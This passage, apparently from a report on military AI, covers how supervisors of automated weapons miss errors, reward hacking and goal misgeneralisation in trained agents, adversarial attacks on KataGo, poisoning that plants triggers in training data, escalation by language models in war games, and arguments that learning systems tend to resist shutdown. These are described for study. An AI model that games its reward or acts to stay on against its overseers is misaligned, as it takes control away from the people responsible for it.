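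The model is crude. If every check took exactly 12 seconds, for example, the average delays would be 36 and 126 seconds instead of 60 and 240. A supervisor can also take the most urgent alert first. Adding a second supervisor helps most, cutting the average delay at 4.75 alerts a minute from 240 seconds to about 16. But two people can clear at most ten alerts a minute, and an attacker with cheap decoys can trigger more than that.

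Planners who choose targets in advance have more time, but a large number of targets can still leave them little time for each. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) compares a hypothetical human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. A single team working round the clock would have three and a half days for each target from the human-led process and 29 minutes for each from the AI system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a real case in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Using the Maven Smart System, software that combines sensor data and helps identify targets, 20 people performed about as well as a targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff had in the 2003 Iraq war.

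### Fast action and fast change

How quickly a system acts is separate from how quickly its policy changes. A system with a fixed policy can act within milliseconds, while a planning aid might change its policy every few seconds but make only one recommendation an hour.

Suppose a policy updates every 10 seconds and a proper review takes 30 minutes. By the end of the review, the policy has changed 180 times, and the reviewer approves a version that is no longer in use. Extra staff would hardly help, because they would also be reviewing outdated versions. The army could stop the learning during each review, which would give up most of the speed it wanted, or it could limit how much the policy can change between reviews.

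The number of updates is a poor guide to how much a system has changed. The frequency-hopping radio described earlier would make 1.8 million updates in half an hour but alter only two ratings. In a neural network, 180 updates might change almost nothing, or they might change the response to one rare kind of target. No public account describes a weapon that updates at this rate, so the example is hypothetical.

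### Why supervisors miss things

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. A person may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or do nothing because the system raised no alert (an error of omission). More reliable automation can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more of these errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Someone who has found 500 recommendations in a row correct has little reason to check the next one carefully.

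Attention also fades when nothing happens. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question reached John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot missile system since the late 1970s. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that sustained watching is hard and stressful mental work, and he considers it unrealistic to expect people who monitor automated systems to do it.

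Supervisors can also lose situational awareness, which is knowing what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People who control a system by hand build up this awareness as they work, but those who only watch have to rebuild it when something goes wrong. Hawley writes that there is considerable evidence that they notice the problem later and take longer to step in. In the queue example, the 12-second check would therefore take longest for the strange alert that most needs a human. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and he is no longer sure what training would be adequate for such a job.

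### What soldiers did in experiments

Until recently, few researchers had tested military personnel for automation bias. The new experiments provide less evidence than one might expect that personnel trust automated systems blindly.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

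On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%, after adjustment for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was not (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

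Both groups in the experiment rejected correct AI advice in about 44 or 45% of trials, but that figure probably overstates their distrust of AI. The number of trials in the analysis is close to the total number of easy pictures with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it. The experiment can't show that military training made the cadets more careful, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were better at the task from the start.

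A larger experiment used a replica of a real Israeli targeting aid. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two tests with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the machine. The gap was widest when many civilians were at risk, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. Closing the gap may not be an improvement, because a detailed explanation could also lead people to accept a wrong recommendation.

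Australian researchers tested whether AI labels change decisions to shoot. In Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues' *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, 81 trainee officers watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each and played the gunner of a remote weapon. In some clips a stranger carried a gun, and in others a phone or a camera. Software-style labels for these objects were correct, wrong or absent. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision. However, the study could have missed a moderate effect because it had so few participants, and the researchers had told the trainees beforehand that the labels might be wrong.

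These results count against the view that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. However, the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian clips lasted about four minutes in total, so neither reproduced a long shift with a system that is nearly always right. Orders can also lead crews to rely too much on a system, just as bias can. If standing procedures require crews to trust a system more than it deserves, as Kahn and colleagues point out, senior officers are at fault, and psychological tests of individual operators will not reveal the problem.

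### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system of radars, control stations and launchers for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Its engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded skies where misidentification is more likely. Hawley had helped with early studies that advised against using automatic mode on ordinary aircraft, but Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made the Army more confident in it.

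At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles, and their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

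The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many causes. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered many types worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

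*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. This makes it hard to attribute the deaths to automation bias alone. The crew did make a check, but neither a broken transponder nor a hostile missile would reply, and they had no other source to consult.

The second shooting followed from an attempt to give people more control. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. Later in the invasion, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the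 batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young operators responsible (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

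Patriot displayed false tracks more than once. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, described in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) how operators saw incoming missiles that did not exist, or friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. Of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units in the war, nine were against Iraqi missiles and two (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007) says in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the Army regarded this share as unacceptable.

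The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that Patriot's procedures suited a heavy missile attack, whereas the 2003 Iraq war involved nine missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. With so few missiles among so many flights, even excellent software can produce a high proportion of false alarms. If it mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of all alarms would be wrong. The board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to software, displays and training.

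Patriot crews were badly prepared for that role. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow everything in the air. Hawley quotes the Army's inquiry as calling Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

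Patriot did not learn from experience but applied fixed criteria programmed by engineers, so the shootings are evidence about supervision, not adaptation. Before the shootings, the Army knew from operational tests that the software could misclassify aircraft, but this information never reached operator training. If a system changed every night, there would be far less time to pass on such a warning.

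After the second shooting, the Air Force slowed Patriot down by barring the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles came, so the new rule was never tested against one, but Hawley notes that they often arrive too soon for a battery to request permission. After tests of a later software version, DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, reported that training still did not adequately prepare operators for complex engagements.

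Having a person decide to fire is not enough for meaningful control either. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea after mistaking them for Houthi missiles. The first jet's crew ejected before it was hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy's investigation found the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The identification system had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

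Distrusting a correct machine can be just as deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### When two fast systems react to each other

An incoming missile does not usually respond to what the defenders do, but opposing automated systems could respond to each other, and the exchange could escalate before anyone on either side understood it.

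Suppose two navies guard a strait with drones. The eastern navy's software orders 1.5 drones forward for every approaching drone it detects, and the western navy's software orders 0.8. If the west begins with 10 drones, the east answers with 15 and the west then sends 12, so each round multiplies the western number by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. If a round takes five seconds, the west is sending 89 drones after a minute. If the western ratio were 0.6 instead, the multiplier would be 0.9 and the west would be sending about three drones after a minute.

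Neither navy can find out whether the systems will escalate by testing only its own software, because the result depends on both ratios. The eastern system de-escalates against one opponent and escalates against another. If either system learns during use, the multiplier could rise above 1 without anyone choosing it.

The best-measured example of such an exchange comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 a US investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that follow the value of 500 large American companies. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, mostly to one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second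 period, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

An automatic rule at the exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Economists still dispute how much the selling program contributed, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market that day with orders he meant to cancel. But the case shows that programs reacting to one another can produce an outcome none of their owners wanted, faster than people can work out what is happening.

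The analogy with war is imperfect. Both sides in the market traded through one exchange, which could pause everyone at once, but nobody has that power over two hostile navies. The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, whereas the sinking of a ship cannot be undone. Falling prices attract buyers, which works against a crash, while losses in battle may provoke retaliation. However, drones and ships move far more slowly than electronic orders and eventually run out, so officers may have minutes where traders had seconds. The comparison is closest for jammers and radars, which can react to each other within milliseconds.

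There is no well-documented case of two weapon systems escalating like this. The argument rests on simple mathematics and one civilian example. Language models have escalated simulated crises in experiments, but those experiments test the models' choices, not the speed of the exchange.

### Deciding before the attack

One reply, which Wood also makes, is that people can exercise control earlier, so they need not decide within the last few seconds. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the usual talk of a human "in the loop" ignores the work people do before a system is switched on and tempts officials to add a person to the process for show. The phrase's meaning also depends on which task the loop refers to. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car but only "on the loop" for keeping the right distance. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon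 to require meaningful human control through various means, at several stages of a system's development and use.

Ship-mounted guns such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper already work like this. They date from the 1970s and use no AI. As Schraagen explains in *Bounded Autonomy*, operators set the minimum and maximum speed and angle of approach for a target and then activate the gun, which fires at anything within those limits. People can think about those settings for days instead of having eight seconds to decide. Earlier decisions could also have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry noted that planners who took account of the Patriot batteries' positions might have given it a different route, and the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft.

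The reply does not settle whether the weapon's target is something the limits were meant to cover. Schraagen acknowledges that these guns also destroy friendly targets that match the settings. The Tornado met every criterion that people had approved for an anti-radiation missile. Narrower criteria would have spared it, but they might also have let a real missile through, and no setting chosen in advance removes that trade-off. Conditions may also change after a limit is set. An area that was empty when the commander drew the map may contain a bus an hour later, and a separate program that enforces the map's boundary will not detect the bus.

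Preset limits also don't settle whether to hold fire when an attack would be lawful. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and Shereshevsky observes that armies often refrain for moral or practical reasons, or because they can't attack everything. He argues from theory, not data, that systems that produce targets quickly will erode this restraint. One remedy he discusses is to presume that a strike based on such a system is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. That threshold is also a preset limit, and someone would still have to decide whether each strike below it is worth making.

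## When the reward teaches the wrong behaviour

Preset limits restrict where, when and against what a weapon may act. Within those limits, a trained policy does whatever raised its reward in training, which may differ from what its designers wanted. The reward may leave out something they wanted, the policy may have learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training, or the weapon may meet conditions that training did not cover. An enemy can also search for these weaknesses.

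### Gaps in the reward

A surveillance drone might train in a simulator and earn one point each time a vehicle comes into view. A drone that searches the whole area for half an hour finds five trucks and earns five points. A drone that drifts from side to side in front of a wood, so that one parked truck disappears behind a tree and reappears every 20 seconds, earns 90 points in the same time. Training will therefore favour drifting. A chart of the reward would show excellent progress, because the drone scores well under the designers' own rule. The earlier drone that learned to stay out of radio range exploited a similar gap between the reward and what its designers wanted.

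In 2016, OpenAI reported training an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, ramming other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

Designers of air-combat software try to close such gaps in advance. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) describes a dogfighting reward with terms for distance, aim, altitude, missile launch and success. The distance term is the negative of the distance to the opponent, so on its own it is highest when the two aircraft collide. The designers therefore give the success bonus only if a missile brings the opponent down.

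Penalties are harder to set. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an aircraft that destroys two opponents and then crosses the boundary of the combat area is meant to end up with a negative total. Suppose a kill earns 10 points and a crossing loses 25. Two kills and a crossing then total minus 5, but three kills and a crossing total plus 5. Training is also based on average reward, so it favours a manoeuvre that guarantees a kill but carries a one-in-five risk of crossing, which is worth 10 − 0.2 × 25 = 5 points on average. The policy will therefore still risk the penalty when the gain is large enough. Designers can raise the penalty, but if they raise it too far, the aircraft may learn to avoid fighting at all.

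A dogfight produces its true score only at the end, so developers often speed up learning by adding smaller rewards along the way, for example for getting behind the opponent. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, warn that these extra rewards often encourage unintended behaviour. They preferred to start their own agents on easy tasks and gradually increase the difficulty.

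### Goals that matched only in training

A policy can also learn the wrong behaviour from a correct reward. Suppose designers reward an escort drone for staying close to a convoy's command vehicle, and the command vehicle drives first in every simulated convoy. Staying close to the first vehicle then earns the same reward, so training cannot distinguish between the two behaviours. If a civilian bus overtakes the convoy on a real road, the drone may follow the bus and skilfully guard it instead.

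Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently. They then retrained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels, and doing this in even 2% of levels made the fault noticeably rarer.

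This repair is easy, but somebody first has to notice that the coin is always in the same place. A battlefield simulator contains many more such regularities, some of which its programmers will have added without thinking about it.

### Unfamiliar conditions

A system may become less competent under distribution shift. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The paper also describes a less obvious danger, that engineers who keep adjusting a weapon until it passes its trials in temperate Europe may make it worse in the tropics, even if its training data included tropical scenes.

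Both military examples are hypothetical, but the general effect is well measured. In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show household objects at odd angles and in unusual places, such as a chair lying on its side. Leading image classifiers were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on these photographs than on the usual test pictures. Drones use similar neural networks to recognise objects in their camera images.

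For aircraft, the most obvious shift is from the simulator to real flight. An official of the long-range programme that used the X-62A told AFRL that it was "critical" to fly the agents to check how the two differ.

A supervisor may be able to tell the faults apart by how the system behaves, and each needs a different repair.

| Fault | Reward in use, if someone calculated it | Behaviour | Usual repair |
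|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the reward | High | Skilful, with the wrong result | Rewrite the reward |
| Wrongly learned goal | Low | Skilful, with the wrong aim | Add training scenes that separate the two goals |
| Loss of competence under distribution shift | Low | Clumsy or erratic | Train in the new conditions, or keep the system out of them |

### AlphaDogfight

The best-known military example of odd behaviour from a trained agent is AlphaDogfight, the 2020 simulator contest that preceded the X-62A flights. Eight teams entered agents that flew simulated F-16s armed only with guns. The winning agent, from the small Maryland company Heron Systems, had trained in more than four billion simulations, according to DIGIT. Under the contest's rules, the agents could not learn during the fights, so each agent's policy was fixed.

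On 20 August 2020 Heron's agent fought an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who used a virtual-reality headset and a joystick. The agent won all five fights, and the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Banger never fired a shot. The agent turned straight towards its opponent, fired head-on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In the fifth fight Banger survived the first passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the agent's plane of flight.

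US pilots in training are normally forbidden to come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on. The rule prevents collisions and also helps in combat, since a pilot who blows up an aircraft at close range may fly into the debris and wreck an engine.

None of this affected the contest's score. Heron's tactic brought 213 kills for 16 losses against other agents. The reward used by the runner-up, Lockheed Martin, suggests how such a tactic can arise. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), the agent's two shooting policies had reward terms for pointing at the opponent, for shots by either side and for staying above a minimum altitude. One policy earned more for shots at closer range, and neither had a separate term that rewarded keeping a safe distance.

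The agents also had perfect information about the state of the fight, which no pilot has. DeMay and colleagues, who helped run the contest, list this among its unrealistic features. Colonel Dan Javorsek, the DARPA official in charge, thought the winner might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", as quoted in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). The 5–0 result is therefore weak evidence about real combat.

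It is better evidence about rules that people take for granted. Pilots know the 500-foot rule and are afraid of dying. The agent had no such rule or fear, so its designers would have needed to build the equivalent of both into its reward or simulator. A commander might accept head-on attacks by a cheap drone with nobody on board, so Heron's tactic was not necessarily a mistake. But a commander should make that choice, and here it resulted from the training.

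Later work put more of these rules into the software. In 2021 the Johns Hopkins APL, which built the simulator, added missiles, fights between teams and safety considerations. But the simulated agents that went on to beat human pilots had not yet learned combat training rules or weapons engagement zones, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). The simulations also lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, which developers added before the live flights, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports.

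This seems to have worked. In the dogfights of September 2023, the AI broke none of the training rules, DARPA told Flying, and the closest passes were at 2,000 feet, not 100. So the agents could follow rules their developers had written down. The flights are weaker evidence of how the agents would behave in situations for which nobody had thought to write a rule, or against an enemy trying to make them fail. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A's trials did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The aircraft has since flown with an infrared sensor, but its opponents have still been cooperating test partners.

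### Attacks on a fixed policy

The best measurements of what a determined opponent can do come from the board game Go. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself. One might expect this to remove its weaknesses, since each version faced an opponent of equal strength.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but could not see the network's adjustable numbers. The first attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without looking ahead, by tricking it into ending the game too early. After the researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

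They trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it found a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically rates its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million steps, which would take a powerful home computer more than an hour per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games.

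The attacking programs play Go poorly. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that he and his colleagues had beaten them "fairly easily". A Go expert on the team learned the trick by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without any help from a computer.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The old attack soon won none of 50 games against a patched version, but after further training the attacker won 47% of 400 games against a patched network at the 4,096-step setting. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: later patched versions of KataGo, a KataGo trained through nine rounds of attack and defence, and a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a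 different type of network.

| Version under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% (a new trick without rings) |
| Patched KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Patched KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
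| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. The attack on the December 2023 version won 65% of games at 4,096 steps and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary. But none of the defences stopped every attack, and most of the successful attacks were variants of the ring that a human beginner can learn to avoid.

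KataGo has become stronger since then. Its website lists a powerful new network from April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that a newer transformer design misreads fewer complicated fights. Neither source gives results against trained attackers. The website's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, and such games did not reveal the original weakness.

Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, although similar attacks had earlier beaten simulated humanoid robots. To attack a weapon this way, an enemy would also need a version of it to practise against, which might come from wreckage. Investigators were able to read the unencrypted computer of the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia. An army that recovered a working policy in this way could train an attacker against it in a simulator, though no public report describes anyone doing this.

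Frequent retraining would make the enemy's work harder. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds when given a modest amount of search, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But the separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computing used to train the final version. An air force that retrained its system every night would probably be safe from attacks the enemy had already found, but it would have no assurance that the system could resist new ones.

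*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) found the same pattern outside games, in an experiment with a humanoid robot. Software agents took turns improving attacks on the robot and defences for it. Without a defence, 30 of 40 attacks disrupted the robot's mission. With defences in place, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs against those disruptive attacks. It also failed in 16 of 30 runs against attacks that had done no harm on their own, so the defences themselves may have disrupted the mission. Later attacks exploited the defences' thresholds. For example, when a defence limited how fast the robot's reported progress could rise, an attacker faked progress just below that limit.

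### False experience

An attacker can practise on a frozen policy for as long as he likes. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a system while an attacker is still trying to find an exploit. In war, however, these updates could let an enemy influence what the system learns.

Jammers are especially vulnerable to this, because a jammer that measures its success from the enemy's transmissions gives the enemy some control over its reward. Suppose a jammer rates its signals with the same formula as the radio described earlier, with α at 0.1. Signal A works and has a rating of 0.9, while signal B is useless and has a rating of 0.3. Whenever the jammer uses A, the enemy's radar crew act as if it had no effect. After 11 apparent failures, A's rating has fallen to 0.28 and the jammer switches to B. The crew now pretend that B blinds them, and 20 apparent successes raise its rating to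 0.91. The jammer will never return to A if the crew keep pretending, and even if they stop when the real attack comes, it will use B 12 times before it switches back.

The jammer's operators would see its success rate rise throughout. An independent measure, such as whether enemy missiles still hit the aircraft the jammer protects, would reveal the deception, but perhaps only after an aircraft had been lost.

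Systems that learn only between missions can also learn from false experience, since the recordings contain whatever the enemy chose to show. In experiments published in 2020, Panagiota Kiourti and colleagues altered the training data of agents that played video games, so that the agents played normally until a small pattern appeared on the screen and then chose bad moves. Changing as little as 0.025% of the data, or one example in 4,000, was enough. The researchers could edit the training data directly, including the rewards, whereas an enemy on the battlefield can usually only stage events and hope that they end up in the data with the label he wants. But engineers who inspect a sample of the recordings overnight could easily miss one bad example in 4,000.

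### Language models in war games

Large language models are a different case. Developers train them to predict text and then to give answers that people or automated graders rate highly, with no reward for handling a military crisis. Armed forces are interested in them as planning aids. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the American Defense Llama and the Chinese army's ChatBIT among systems that developers have demonstrated.

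In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how such models behave in a simulated crisis. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each game, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 games. All five models escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict, and none showed a statistically significant tendency to de-escalate over the course of the games. A few games included nuclear strikes, and the model without safety training was the most violent.

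Newer models have not shown more restraint in every setting. Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in February 2026 in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Over 21 games and 329 turns, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attack was rare. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

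These models' policies stayed fixed during the games, and the models adapted only by reading the record of earlier turns, like the air-combat network with a memory. The studies therefore can't show what a system that learns from a crisis would do.

The results also depend heavily on the scenario and the prompt. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was fairly passive without a time limit but much more aggressive with a deadline. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. In 2025 Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter repeated Rivera's set-up with two simple changes that need no technical skill, and escalation fell substantially.

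The 95% figure thus comes from three models in one family of games, which included nuclear weapons as an option from the start, and is not an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis. If a headquarters uses such a model as an adviser, the model's sensitivity to wording may matter more than its average aggression. Two staff officers could describe the same crisis differently and receive opposite advice, without either knowing that the wording was the reason.

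### Are these ordinary defects?

Testing can usually find gaps in the reward, just as it finds defects in other complicated machines. Anyone who watched a replay could see the boat going round in circles or Heron's agent missing its opponents by 100 feet. Such behaviour earns a high reward, so it tends to appear often in training, where it harms nobody. Developers can then change the reward and train again.

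Testing is less dependable for catching wrongly learned goals and problems caused by distribution shift, even with many tests. A thousand test convoys with the command vehicle in front would not reveal the escort drone's fault, but one convoy in a different order might. Testers have to think of the right change, and people outside the project sometimes think of it first. The US Marines who somersaulted past a surveillance system found a weakness that its developers had presumably not considered.

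KataGo is the strongest evidence against relying on ordinary tests. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the ring. Researchers found the weakness only when they trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. Armed forces can do the same before they field a system, and it need not take much computing. The first attack on KataGo took 0.13% of the computing used to train it, and the ring attack took 14%. Testers could then find some faults that would otherwise appear only against a live opponent. But new versions of the ring attack still worked a year and a half after the first patch.

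False experience is harder to test for, because the enemy decides what to stage and can wait until the system is in service. Testers can check whether a particular deception works on a jammer, but they can't test every deception a radar crew might invent.

A commander can plan around a fault that testers have found, such as the weapon's tendency to confuse bulldozers with tanks. But if the enemy knows of a weakness and the commander does not, even the system's own estimate of its performance can mislead the commander. Someone watching KataGo's display would have seen a 99% chance of victory until it was too late to save the game.

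## Whether learning systems come to seek power or resist being stopped

Training can in principle make a system harder to switch off, as with the hypothetical drone that learned to fly behind hills, where a recall signal could not reach it. The attacks on KataGo made it lose games but did not make it harder to switch off.

Some researchers expect capable systems in general to behave this way, whatever their designers reward. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it is still running, has resources and is free from interference, so systems with very different goals may all act to stay on. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Acting to gain or keep such advantages is called power-seeking, even if the system has no wish to rule over anyone. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued for the idea informally from 2008 onwards, and others have since tried to prove it.

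### Why most rewards favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a situation s and a possible reward R, they take the highest discounted total that any policy could collect from s onwards, written V*(s). They subtract R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer change that. Then they average the result over many possible rewards:

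Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The factor in front turns a total over many steps into an average per step.

Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown and stay off for good, or stay on and then settle in one of three other outcomes. Each of the four outcomes, including shutdown, has a random score between 0 and 1, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. The score for shutdown averages 0.5, while the highest of the other three, which the agent can choose if it stays on, averages 0.75. Measured by the average score it can get, the agent therefore has more power while it is on.

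Staying on is also the best choice three times in four, because each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest score and only one of them is shutdown. If staying on kept nine outcomes open instead of three, it would be best nine times in ten.

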